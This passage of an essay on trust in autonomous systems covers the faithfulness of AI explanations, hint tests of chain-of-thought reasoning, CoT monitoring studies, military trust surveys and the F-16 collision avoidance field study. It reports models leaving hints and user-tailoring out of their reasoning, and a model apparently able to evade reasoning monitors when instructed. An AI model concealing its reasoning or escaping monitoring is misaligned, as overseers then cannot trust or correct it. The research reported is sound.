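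Those highlights would be useful in the way a warning light is. An officer could reasonably rely on them after seeing them appear at the right times, but her trust would rest on their track record, not on what they seemed to show. In unfamiliar conditions, where reasons should help most, she would have no basis for trusting them.

Plausible explanations may still be more faithful on average. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in language models, but the sample was small. Another language model rated the plausibility. The officer could not use such an average to decide whether to believe a particular report.

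### Where explanations come from

The most direct source of a true explanation is a model simple enough to read, such as the short list of rules that Rudin recommends for predicting rearrest. The explanation is the rule that made the decision, so it should be faithful. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that somebody has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, until later work cast doubt on that use. A readable rule such as "turn if the icing risk exceeds 0.3" also explains little if an opaque network calculated the risk.

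A second method fits an explanation to an opaque model afterwards. The best-known techniques, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to an answer. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the opaque model's answer to each, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP credits each input with the average amount it adds to the answer in combination with the others. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes both as simple models that learn to predict the opaque one's behaviour on similar cases.

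A list of separate contributions can mislead when inputs matter only in combination. Suppose the aircraft turns back only if the air is below freezing and there is cloud ahead. With a warm, clear night as the baseline, SHAP would assign half the credit to cold and half to cloud. An officer might conclude that cold alone takes the aircraft halfway to turning back, but cold has no effect in clear air.

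A third kind of explanation, called chain of thought, is the reasoning a language model writes out before its final answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can influence the answer. But the model learned from human text, and can write a justification that a person might give whether or not it matches the model's own calculation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also attributes such mismatches to models' tendencies to agree with the user and to invent facts.

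Engineers of autonomous systems have readily accepted this kind of explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that used chain of thought treated it as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

### Changing the input

The basic test of faithfulness needs no access to the machine's inner workings. Engineers could take a flight on which the patrol aircraft turned north and gave ice as the reason, then rerun it in a simulator with the ice removed from the forecast and everything else unchanged. If the aircraft still turns north, they have reason to doubt its explanation.

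Next, testers add something that should not matter, such as a note in the mission file that last night's aircraft went north. Suppose they repeat 100 flights on which the aircraft went south, and 40 now go north. If only 10 of the explanations for those 40 flights mention the note, the explanations reveal its influence 25 per cent of the time.

That figure needs correcting if the software does not always make the same choice. Suppose 8 of the 100 flights would have gone north on a second run without the note. The note then caused only about 32 changes, and the rate rises to 31 per cent. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests of language models should allow for this variation, since a model's answers and explanations can both differ from run to run. It also cites evidence that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers worse, so a model may behave differently in a test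 than in use.

Removing an input can also give the wrong result. If two sensors detect the same ice, the aircraft will still turn north after engineers remove one of the readings, even though both were good reasons to turn. The engineers would have to remove each reading alone and then both together.

### Hints that language models leave out

Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early test of chain of thought in 2023. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' final answers, but the written reasoning did not mention it.

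Those models predate the current reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. They still leave many out. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) gives the main results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest.

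Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of those cases. This rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across models and was not consistently higher for larger ones.

Young used two methods to decide what counted as an acknowledgement. In the first, a Claude model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

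| Hint | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

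The gap for the professor's opinion is very large. Reasoning that names the professor and then argues for his answer on other grounds would pass the phrase search but might fail the Claude judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in this study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a different judge and possible updates to the model. The percentages therefore aren't fixed ratings of a model's truthfulness, but both studies found that reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer.

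Users may see even less than the researchers did, because many products show only the final answer. Young's keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87 per cent of the reasoning but only 29 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The search was crude, but a difference that large matters for an officer who sees two lines of text on a screen while the full reasoning is stored in a log.

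### Information that arrives through sensors and tools

In most of these tests the hint is part of the user's message, but an autonomous system gets most of its information from instruments, databases and other programs. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how the hint reaches the model. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence came either in the user's message or, in identical words, from a software tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as a batch of emails, from which the model had to infer the user's views.

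The test was whether a model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views, a stricter standard than whether it mentioned them. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence of those views came from a tool than when it came from a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the views.

The share of all answers that follow the user's views without any record of the decision is

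share that follow × (1 − share of those with a record)

Suppose half of a model's answers follow the user's views. If the reasoning records this in 80 per cent of those cases, an inspector who reads the log will miss 10 cases in every 100 answers. If it records this in only 30 per cent, she will miss 35. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between message and tool.

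Political opinions are very different from weather data, so these figures may not apply to an aircraft. But they are a reason to test the aircraft's explanations with information from its real sensors as well as with typed instructions.

### Cars that ignore their own reasoning

Some experimental driving models write out their reasoning and also plan a path for the car. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether the path depends on the reasoning. Planning quality fell sharply when they removed information about the car's own motion and its route, but hardly changed when they removed the written reasoning. They suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not guide the car.

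*CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced the reasoning in two driving models with false text. For the same scene, it inserted arguments for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration. The models planned nearly identical paths as long as they had camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. The text had no measurable influence on one model, and it had a little on the other only after the researchers removed the images.

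This is more serious than leaving out a hint, because a passenger who read "slowing for the cyclist" would assume that the model's reasoning about the cyclist had slowed the car. The text might still be accurate on most journeys, since the model produces both the text and the path from the same images. But if the two disagreed, nothing in the model would correct the mismatch. To find out how often they agree, a researcher could erase the cyclist from the images and see whether both the text and the path change.

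### Whether an omission makes an explanation false

No short account can include everything that affected a decision. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. An officer who says she sent the lifeboat because of a distress flare is not lying if she doesn't mention that the sea was calm.

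They took three small models whose reasoning failed the hint test at least 80 per cent of the time and applied other tests to the failures. One test replaced the entire reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than a fifth of the cases, so in those cases the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. Another test altered the model to make it forget a single step of its reasoning. For one model, this changed the answer in at least half the cases where the test was possible.

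These results show that such reasoning can affect a model's answer, but they give less reason to think a reader can rely on it. A professor's opinion could lead a model to construct a real argument for the professor's answer, and that argument could then determine the model's answer. A reader would still not know why the model argued for that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many versions of the reasoning for each question. With 16 versions, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once. They take this as evidence that single versions leave the hint out for brevity. But the result would be the same if each version independently had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning him. An officer who sees only one version would usually not learn about the professor. For hints in attached data or visual marks, extra versions made little difference.

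*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes a test closer to what operators need. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction. According to the paper's full title, language models' explanations of themselves do help. An incomplete explanation can pass this test, but one that pointed the officer to the wrong cause, like the report of ice on a westerly wind, would fail.

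### What people can learn from imperfect reasoning

Engineers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, which does not require every sentence to be true. OpenAI has credited this kind of monitoring with helping its researchers reduce misbehaviour, according to Gizmodo. But monitoring depends on the reasoning staying informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and Astra can sometimes escape detection when testers instruct it to.

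OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Someone could therefore reasonably trust Astra more than Sol for its performance but trust its written reasoning less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading what they write.

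The trend may continue for technical reasons. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

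The best evidence that imperfect reasoning is still useful comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether a model's written reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor the model. METR gave models mathematics problems they could not solve unaided, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were plain, while others took several steps to work out. The answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess, whereas in Anthropic's multiple-choice questions a lucky guess could look like hidden use of a hint.

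In 21,272 runs where a model needed written reasoning to understand the clue, METR found only three in which it plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's. If the clue were "7 + 8 × 2", a model that claimed to have seen that calculation in a dream, and then worked it out, would pass. A reader would get a false account of where the numbers came from, but could see that they were unrelated to the problem.

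METR then had another model look for signs that a clue had been used, without showing it the clues. The model caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. If only 10 runs in 1,000 used a clue, it would catch nearly all of them but also wrongly flag about 38 others, leaving engineers about 48 logs to check instead of 1,000.

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is least dependable on easy tasks. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues in which deleting all of a model's reasoning barely changed its accuracy on easy questions but greatly reduced it on hard ones. If a model can answer without written reasoning, that reasoning need not reflect how it reached the answer. Amii concludes that people should not use chain of thought to ensure safety,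 or even to find the causes of poor performance.

That claim is too strong, given how often METR's detector succeeded. But METR used a deliberately unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, and the models date from 2025. METR's results held up under modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning, but OpenAI's tests suggest that a newer model can sometimes hide its reasoning. Also, a log that helps an engineer find faults after a flight does not necessarily give the officer a reason she can believe during the flight.

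Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever build a perfectly faithful explanation, and propose asking where an explanation is faithful enough to use. Engineers could take a thousand simulated flights in which the patrol aircraft reported turning to avoid ice, remove the ice, and count how often the aircraft no longer turned. If it no longer turned in 980 of them, the officer would have good grounds for believing that reason. She would still need a separate test before believing its reasons for reporting a boat.

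## Surveys of soldiers, officers and civilians

Few people who will work with autonomous systems will see the results of tests like these. Many already have opinions about such machines, and may accept or resist them for reasons unrelated to whether the machines' explanations are faithful. Researchers have surveyed soldiers, officers and the public to learn those reasons.

| Respondents | Number | Kind of system | What they compared or rated |
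|---|---|---|---|
| US personnel who direct air strikes or help to, 2014–15 | About 450 | Remotely controlled drones | Strikes by drones and by aircraft with a pilot on board |
| Australian officer cadets and midshipmen | About 800 | Autonomous systems | The importance of 13 considerations |
| Staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence | 239 | Both | One attack, by a human-operated or an autonomous drone |
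| Civilians recruited online for a second Dutch study | 294 | Both | The same attack |
| Officers at two US war colleges, October 2023 | Nearly 100 | AI technology under varying human control | Scenarios that varied nine features |
| US officer-training cadets, November 2023 | Nearly 500 | AI technology under varying human control | The same kind of scenarios |

None of these researchers compared respondents who were given explanations of a machine's decisions with respondents who were not, so the surveys cannot measure the effect of explanations. They are more useful for learning what people want from a machine before they will accept it.

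### Pilots with something at stake

Joint terminal attack controllers direct air attacks close to friendly troops, and joint fires observers help them find targets. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) describe a survey in which they asked both groups whether they preferred a strike from a crewed aircraft or an armed drone. The drones were remotely piloted Predators and Reapers.

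*Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) reports that 63 per cent of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft in scenarios with a high risk to both aircrew and ground troops. Almost 90 per cent did when the enemy was nearby and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high. Controllers interviewed for an article in War on the Rocks said they wanted a "warm fuzzy", the reassurance of talking to a pilot who had something at stake.

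A lack of explanations cannot account for this preference. Reaper crews talk to controllers by radio much as other crews do, so a controller can ask a remote pilot why the aircraft turned away just as easily as a pilot on board. The wish for a pilot who shares the danger is closer to benevolence in Mayer's model of trust. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot at risk either, and displaying its reasons would not change that.

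In interviews, Macdonald and Schneider also asked controllers to choose between ten remotely piloted A-10s, a ground-attack aircraft that many of them loved, and one A-10 with a pilot on board. The controllers chose the one with a pilot on board. Askonas and Howard object that this question plays on attachment to the A-10, but attachment alone cannot explain the choice because both options were A-10s. Their stronger objection is that nobody had ever worked with a remotely piloted A-10, and people find it hard to judge a machine they have to imagine.

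Askonas and Howard suspect that most respondents also had little experience of real drones. On average, drones had carried out only 20 per cent of the strikes that respondents had directed. Macdonald and Schneider found that respondents who had used drones for an above-average share of their strikes were slightly keener on them, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Respondents who had more contact with drone pilots, by phone or in person, were twice as likely as the others to prefer drones and twice as likely to have no preference, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.11). These results are compatible with experience building trust, but they are not good evidence for it.

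The drones' record did not justify the fear of friendly fire. Askonas and Howard count one documented case of a drone hitting American troops in Iraq or Afghanistan, and dozens involving crewed aircraft. The comparison is rough because there were many more crewed aircraft.

The sharpest criticism of Macdonald and Schneider came from drone crews and other officers, who had a stake in the findings. In *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018) point out that Macdonald and Schneider define trust as willingness to use a drone, and that controllers used drones constantly. In the fighting for the Libyan city of Sirte, over 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to put friendly troops at significant risk, and some landed within 25 metres of them. In Manbij, Syria, drones carried out about 40 per cent of all coalition strikes.

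This is convincing evidence that controllers were willing to use drones, but not that they preferred them. The Sirte figure is a share of Reaper strikes, not of danger-close strikes. If Reapers made 100 strikes in a battle, 70 of them danger close, and crewed aircraft made 1,000, 300 of them danger close, then controllers would have given 81 per cent of the danger-close strikes to crewed aircraft. They may also have chosen a Reaper because its small missile was less likely to hurt people nearby, whatever they thought of its pilot. The survey measured preference and the combat records show use, so both sides could be right.

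Anderson and colleagues also criticise the sample. It included observers, who are not certified to direct strikes, and the researchers found respondents by asking each one to suggest others, which tends to recruit friends with similar views. Opinions may also have changed since early 2015. Scharre predicted in CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) that troops would learn to trust drones. Even a perfect sample would have shown only how controllers felt about remote pilots.

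### One attack by two kinds of drone

Two Dutch studies published in 2019 compared the two kinds of system directly. Respondents read about a drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul. It detects a car approaching at high speed, with four people and what look like large weapons inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. The drone attacks, killing everyone in the car and five children playing nearby.

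Respondents read the same story except for its description of the drone. One group read that a human operated the drone, another that it was autonomous, and a third that the autonomous drone "independently deliberates between a series of options" and weighs the pros and cons before it attacks.

The 239 respondents at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 military and 90 civilian, trusted the human-operated drone more than either version of the autonomous drone, with an average trust score of 41 against 30 for each. They were also less anxious about the human-operated drone (53 against 67 and 72) and thought its actions showed more respect for human dignity. However, they blamed it more for the deaths (23 against 15 and 18).

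Trust and blame can rise together because both are easier to direct at a person. Someone who reads that a human operated the drone can imagine the operator being careful, and can also hold him responsible for the deaths of five children. The result supports the argument from responsibility in this respect, since respondents seem to have struggled to find anyone to blame for the autonomous attack. An explanation of the drone's decision would help only if it identified a person responsible for it.

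The 294 civilians recruited online answered differently. They trusted both kinds of drone equally and saw no difference in dignity, but they blamed the autonomous drone more, were more anxious about it and supported it less. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have missed these reservations. The contrast between the studies may not be due to military service, because more than a third of the ministry's respondents were civilians and the two samples differed in other ways.

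Of everything these researchers varied, the line about deliberation comes closest to an explanation. It describes in general terms how the drone decides, and adding it did not change trust among the ministry's staff. But it also makes the drone sound more independent, which could have cancelled any benefit from the description. All the respondents already knew why the drone attacked, because the story mentions the speeding car, the weapons and the driver's identity. The studies therefore compare autonomous and human-operated drones when the reasons for the attack are known, and even then the ministry's staff trusted the autonomous one less.

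### The conditions officers set

The Australian survey asked roughly 800 cadets and midshipmen about autonomous systems. Most would not want to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to iHLS's *Enhancing Trust in Manned-Unmanned Teams*. The benefits most likely to persuade them were less harm to civilians, allied forces and their own side. They also cared about whether the system was safe, accurate and reliable. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, adds that lower running costs, which senior officials often advertise, hardly mattered to them.

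Most of these conditions concern performance. Krause also reports that the British Ministry of Defence assumes people will trust a system more the better they understand its technology, and considers a "mechanical understanding" essential. This assumption comes from a planning document, not a survey, and refers to general knowledge that soldiers could gain in training. The Australian researchers recommended practice with robots throughout officer training. In a paper described by iHLS, US Marine Corps major Daniel Yurkovich similarly proposes that marines help train their AI teammates in simulation. He argues that marines who neither understand these teammates nor work with them daily will come to mistrust them.

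Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, tested such conditions in an experiment described in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). Officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. Each officer rated nine versions of the story from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). A computer randomly varied nine features of the technology and its results, including its precision, how much control people had, and how many civilians died.

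This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature changes the rating when the others vary at random. The table gives some of Lushenko's estimates, converted back to the five-point scale.

| Change in the story | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.44 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.36 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of making strikes | +0.28 |
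| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.20 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.36 |
| The most civilian deaths instead of the fewest | −1.24 |

Full autonomy lowered trust further when the technology was used for strikes. But more human control did not always mean more trust, since officers trusted manually operated AI less than AI that shared control with people.

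Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, but the size of each effect depends on the range of values the researcher chose. Civilian deaths in Lushenko's stories ranged from at most two to more than a thousand, while the lowest level of precision was still "moderate". If he had included a machine that hit the wrong target half the time, precision might have mattered much more.

Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, concludes from the same survey that service members question the merits of working with such machines. The averages suggest milder doubts. Even fully autonomous technology scored about 3.4, slightly on the side of trust, though the average fell below neutral, to 2.9, in stories with the most civilian deaths. His later article presents the results as evidence about AI advice on strategy, but the officers read about ground, air and space systems used by an army at war, so it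 is safer to treat their answers as opinions about battlefield technology.

Explanation was not one of the nine features. Officers could also describe their reasoning in their own words, and the ones Lushenko quotes mention human oversight, accountability, precision, casualties and international law, but none asks for the machine's reasons. One wrote that for strike systems without an accountable human, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy", which is a demand for a good track record. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", and an explanation would probably not change his mind. However, the officers had just rated nine stories built from the same list of features, which may have kept them from thinking of other concerns.

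Lushenko gave a version of the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept a less precise machine if it contributed a lot to the mission. This combination is worrying because the cadets will probably work more closely with these machines than their seniors will.

### How wording changes public opinion

In a poll published in February 2021, 56 per cent of people in Britain opposed lethal autonomous weapons, as Krause reports. Their main reasons were moral objections and a lack of accountability, followed by fear of technical failure. In the United States, Horowitz found in 2016 that opposition to developing such weapons fell by nearly 20 percentage points if adversaries were developing them too, and by ten if respondents read that the weapons were a military necessity.

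By contrast, the officers Lushenko surveyed did not trust AI more when China or Russia had also adopted it. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Horowitz asked whether the country should develop a weapon, while Lushenko asked whether officers trusted one, and a person who fears falling behind may want a weapon she does not trust.

Wording affects answers about remotely controlled drones just as strongly. The political scientist Sarah Kreps found that support for drone strikes was around 52 per cent with a standard question, but 27 to 29 per cent when the question cast doubt on whether the targets were combatants and mentioned possible harm to civilians. CNAS (2016) complains that pollsters rarely compare drones with the alternatives or ask people for their reasons.

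Many respondents also know little about the machines. Macdonald and Schneider report on the blog Political Violence at a Glance that most Americans in their survey believed drones were more precise than crewed aircraft and could fly in the same weather. These respondents' trust may rest on abilities that drones don't have. If so, accurate information might lower their trust, and it should.

Some surveys have varied the machine's performance. Lushenko cites work by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka in which Americans' approval of fully autonomous weapons fell most when the weapons tended to hit the wrong targets. He also cites a survey by Kreps and colleagues in which people preferred AI that was more accurate and less autonomous, while regulation made no difference. Soldiers and civilians seem to agree about accuracy and human control, but the officers Lushenko surveyed cared more about the rules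 than civilians did.

### From stated trust to use

Most respondents in these surveys judged machines they had never used, and none risked anything by their answers. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, also warns that officers can approve technology they do not trust, so a survey of trust may poorly predict what they will use.

Researchers can come closer to real behaviour by asking respondents to make a decision, as Kahn and colleagues did with West Point cadets. According to Defense One (2026), one of their hypotheses was that the pressures of battle make military personnel more inclined to trust faulty advice. A questionnaire cannot reproduce that pressure, and Lushenko acknowledges that his did not capture the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

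A conjoint experiment could still test how much officers value explanations. A researcher could add explanation as a tenth feature, with some stories describing a machine that gives no reasons, some a machine whose methods the crew learned in training, and some a machine that explains each decision. If precision and past failures also varied, the results would show how much accuracy officers would give up for an explanation. But the officers would be rating the promise of an explanation without having read one. Like the users in DARPA's programme, they might prefer explanations that do not always improve their performance, and so give up a lot of accuracy for something that would not help them.

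## Systems in service: flight tests, field studies and accidents

The officers in Lushenko's survey rated machines they had never used, but American fighter pilots have flown for more than a decade with a system that takes over the controls without any explanation at the time. Researchers questioned F-16 pilots about it over three years, so the system is a good real-world test of whether people need an explanation before they can trust an autonomous system.

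### How the collision avoidance system takes over

A pilot can fly a sound aircraft into the ground because he has lost track of which way is up, or because a hard turn has drained the blood from his brain and made him pass out. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of the aircraft when it detects an imminent crash. The F-35 version compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain and starts its recovery "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. On the F-16, the system levels the wings, pulls up at 5 G (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot.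 Older systems only warned the pilot. They raised false alarms, pilots did not always recognise the warning or respond correctly, and an unconscious pilot could not respond at all.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the design's three rules in order of priority. The system must do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision comes last because pilots can switch the system off. Many would do so if it interrupted their low-level attacks, and it could not save them while it was off.

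The engineers therefore had to find how late the system must act to avoid annoying pilots. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between when an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would clear the ground. Earlier designers had measured nuisance by height, which works badly because 300 metres is plenty in level flight but far too little in a steep dive.

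Suppose that in one dive a pilot would choose to pull up seven seconds before impact, and even the hardest pull-up has to begin at least five seconds before. The system then has two seconds to act. A message such as "terrain ahead, pulling up" would take much of that time to read, and the pilot could do nothing useful with it.

Two arrows, known as chevrons, appear on the transparent display in front of the pilot and move together as he approaches the point where the system would take over. This forecast belongs to level 3, the expected outcome, in the three-level model of transparency that Chen and colleagues developed. The chevrons show him when the system is about to act but not how it calculated this.

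### What the test pilots said

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California and looked for common themes in their answers. The most important theme was that the system avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, which they had seen in testing, and the chevrons, which helped them anticipate its actions. They liked the 5 G pull-up because it matched their training.

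None of these explains a decision. Two concern performance, and a familiar manoeuvre makes the machine predictable without explaining its reasoning. The chevrons come closest, but Lyons and colleagues worry that a pilot who can see how much room he has left may take greater risks.

The test pilots were unusual users because they repeatedly flew the system in conditions that trigger it, which gave them far more direct evidence than an ordinary squadron pilot would get in years. The researchers also found the themes by reading transcripts, so their ranking is a matter of judgement.

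Their worry about the chevrons was reasonable. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots and found that the chevrons could change how they flew. By the third year, pilots were using them when they practised strafing (diving at a ground target and firing the aircraft's gun). The chevrons may have made strafing safer by showing pilots when to pull out, or may have encouraged them to dive lower. Finding out would require comparing dives with and without the chevrons.

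### Three years with the F-16 squadrons

The system met "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of US military slides on the website of Australia's society of air safety investigators. But Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's fighters, reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights, in a programme that ended in 2010. By the statistical standard applied earlier to two hundred flights, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 550 recoveries.

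The Air Force brought the system into its fleet in September 2014 (Lachance 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*). The study of operational pilots began soon afterwards. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons 2021) summarises the study's results for the F-16.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
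| Share who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Knowledge of the system | Little, with a lot of confusion | Growing | Part of the pilot curriculum |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |

In the first year, some units flew with the system switched off, and pilots turned it off for formation flights. The test record had not convinced everyone. Pilots respected the testers, which helped, but hardly anyone knew how the system behaved outside tests. It also made many early errors in service, which were unexpected after its perfect test record.

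Explanations helped pilots get over the system's errors. Lyons notes that technical information and the pilots' beliefs about the cause were key. Ho and colleagues found that trust developed partly because pilots blamed faults on hardware. Similarly, students in Dzindolet's experiments kept trusting an aid once researchers had told them why it might err. The pilots' experience is fair evidence that explanations can preserve trust after a failure, but pilots did not need these explanations in the cockpit. The explanations also helped only if they were true. A pilot who blamed a software fault on a loose connector would have trusted the system too much.

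In the second year, the system's performance influenced trust most, especially its rescue of a student, which Lyons calls the tipping point. He says the video of that rescue became "kind of legendary". This was very probably the 2016 rescue of an F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in flight. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, describes a video of the 2016 event from the head-up display.

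The video let pilots watch the system work with someone like themselves on board. That may be why it changed minds, even though a fourth confirmed rescue added little to the evidence from three earlier ones and 1,670 successful tests. Many pilots would also have known the danger of flying into the ground. An auditorium at Edwards is named after a test pilot who died that way in 2001, along with the photographer flying with him. In an Air Force Reserve Command article, the commander of his old squadron says the system could have saved them both.

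Videos of rescues could also make pilots trust the system too much, because they showed only successes. Ho and colleagues found that in the first year pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism. It is less clear whether they were still as sceptical in the third year. Very high trust in a very reliable system may be calibrated, but a pilot who expects it to save him every time may fly lower.

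### Whether the pilots needed an explanation

By the third year, all the pilots trusted Auto GCAS, although it gave them no explanation of its decisions as it made them. About two-thirds had never experienced an activation, so they could not have had one of their own explained afterwards either. Taken literally, the claim that pilots cannot trust a system without an explanation of its decisions is false for Auto GCAS.

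The evidence fits better with the claim that people need a general understanding of a machine to trust it. Knowledge and trust rose together, and by the third year instructors were teaching the system as part of the curriculum. The first-year pilots seem to have had some trust in the system while they were still confused about how it worked, but their trust varied a lot. The group could have consisted of a few well-informed pilots who trusted the system and many confused ones who didn't, as the claim predicts. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that individual pilots who knew little still trusted the system.

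Someone who believes in explanations can also reply that Auto GCAS is too easy a case. It should activate only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, so a pilot who knows its purpose already knows why it acted, and needs an explanation only when it acts unnecessarily. By contrast, the coastal patrol aircraft might turn north because of ice, fuel, another aircraft or a mistake, and the officer cannot work out which from knowing its purpose. Pilots' trust in Auto GCAS therefore shows that people can do without explanations from a machine with one narrow task, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine that chooses among many actions for many reasons.

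The study also cannot show how much each influence contributed, because they all changed together. Between the first year and the third, pilots heard about more rescues, watched the video, learned about the system in training and experienced more activations. The Air Force also told them to practise with a related function that let them trigger the recovery themselves, so they knew what it felt like. Suppose average trust had risen from 50 to 85 out of 100. The video might account for 30 of those points and the training for 5, or the reverse, and the averages would be the same.

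Researchers could have separated the effects of the course and the video by giving half the squadrons the course in the first year and the video in the second, and the other half the reverse. Comparing the two halves after one year would have shown which had the larger effect. But few commanders would withhold safety training from half their pilots for an experiment. The samples also shrank over time. If pilots who disliked the system were less willing to take part in later years, trust would appear to rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

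*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) reports a strong relationship between how useful 142 F-16 pilots thought the system was and their "usage behavior". But both measures came from the same survey, so pilots who simply liked the system would tend to score high on both.

### Measuring trust in a dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme set out to measure trust in a machine that had many more choices to make. The agency wanted software to fly the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle, which would work only if the pilot trusted the software enough to stop watching it.

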